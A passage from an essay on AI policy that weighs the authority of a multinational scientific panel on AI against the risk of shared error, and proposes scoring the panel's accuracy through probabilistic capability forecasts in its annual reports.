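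Authority is still useful. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to be able to justify their decisions in public, and a minister can do that more easily by citing a report that many countries commissioned than by citing one forecaster's blog. The danger is that many governments will make the same mistake if the report is wrong.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could also earn a reputation for accuracy. Its members serve three-year terms, and it will produce its next annual report for a meeting of governments in May 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. If each report gave probabilities for what AI would be able to do a year later, outsiders could begin scoring the members' accuracy before their terms ended.
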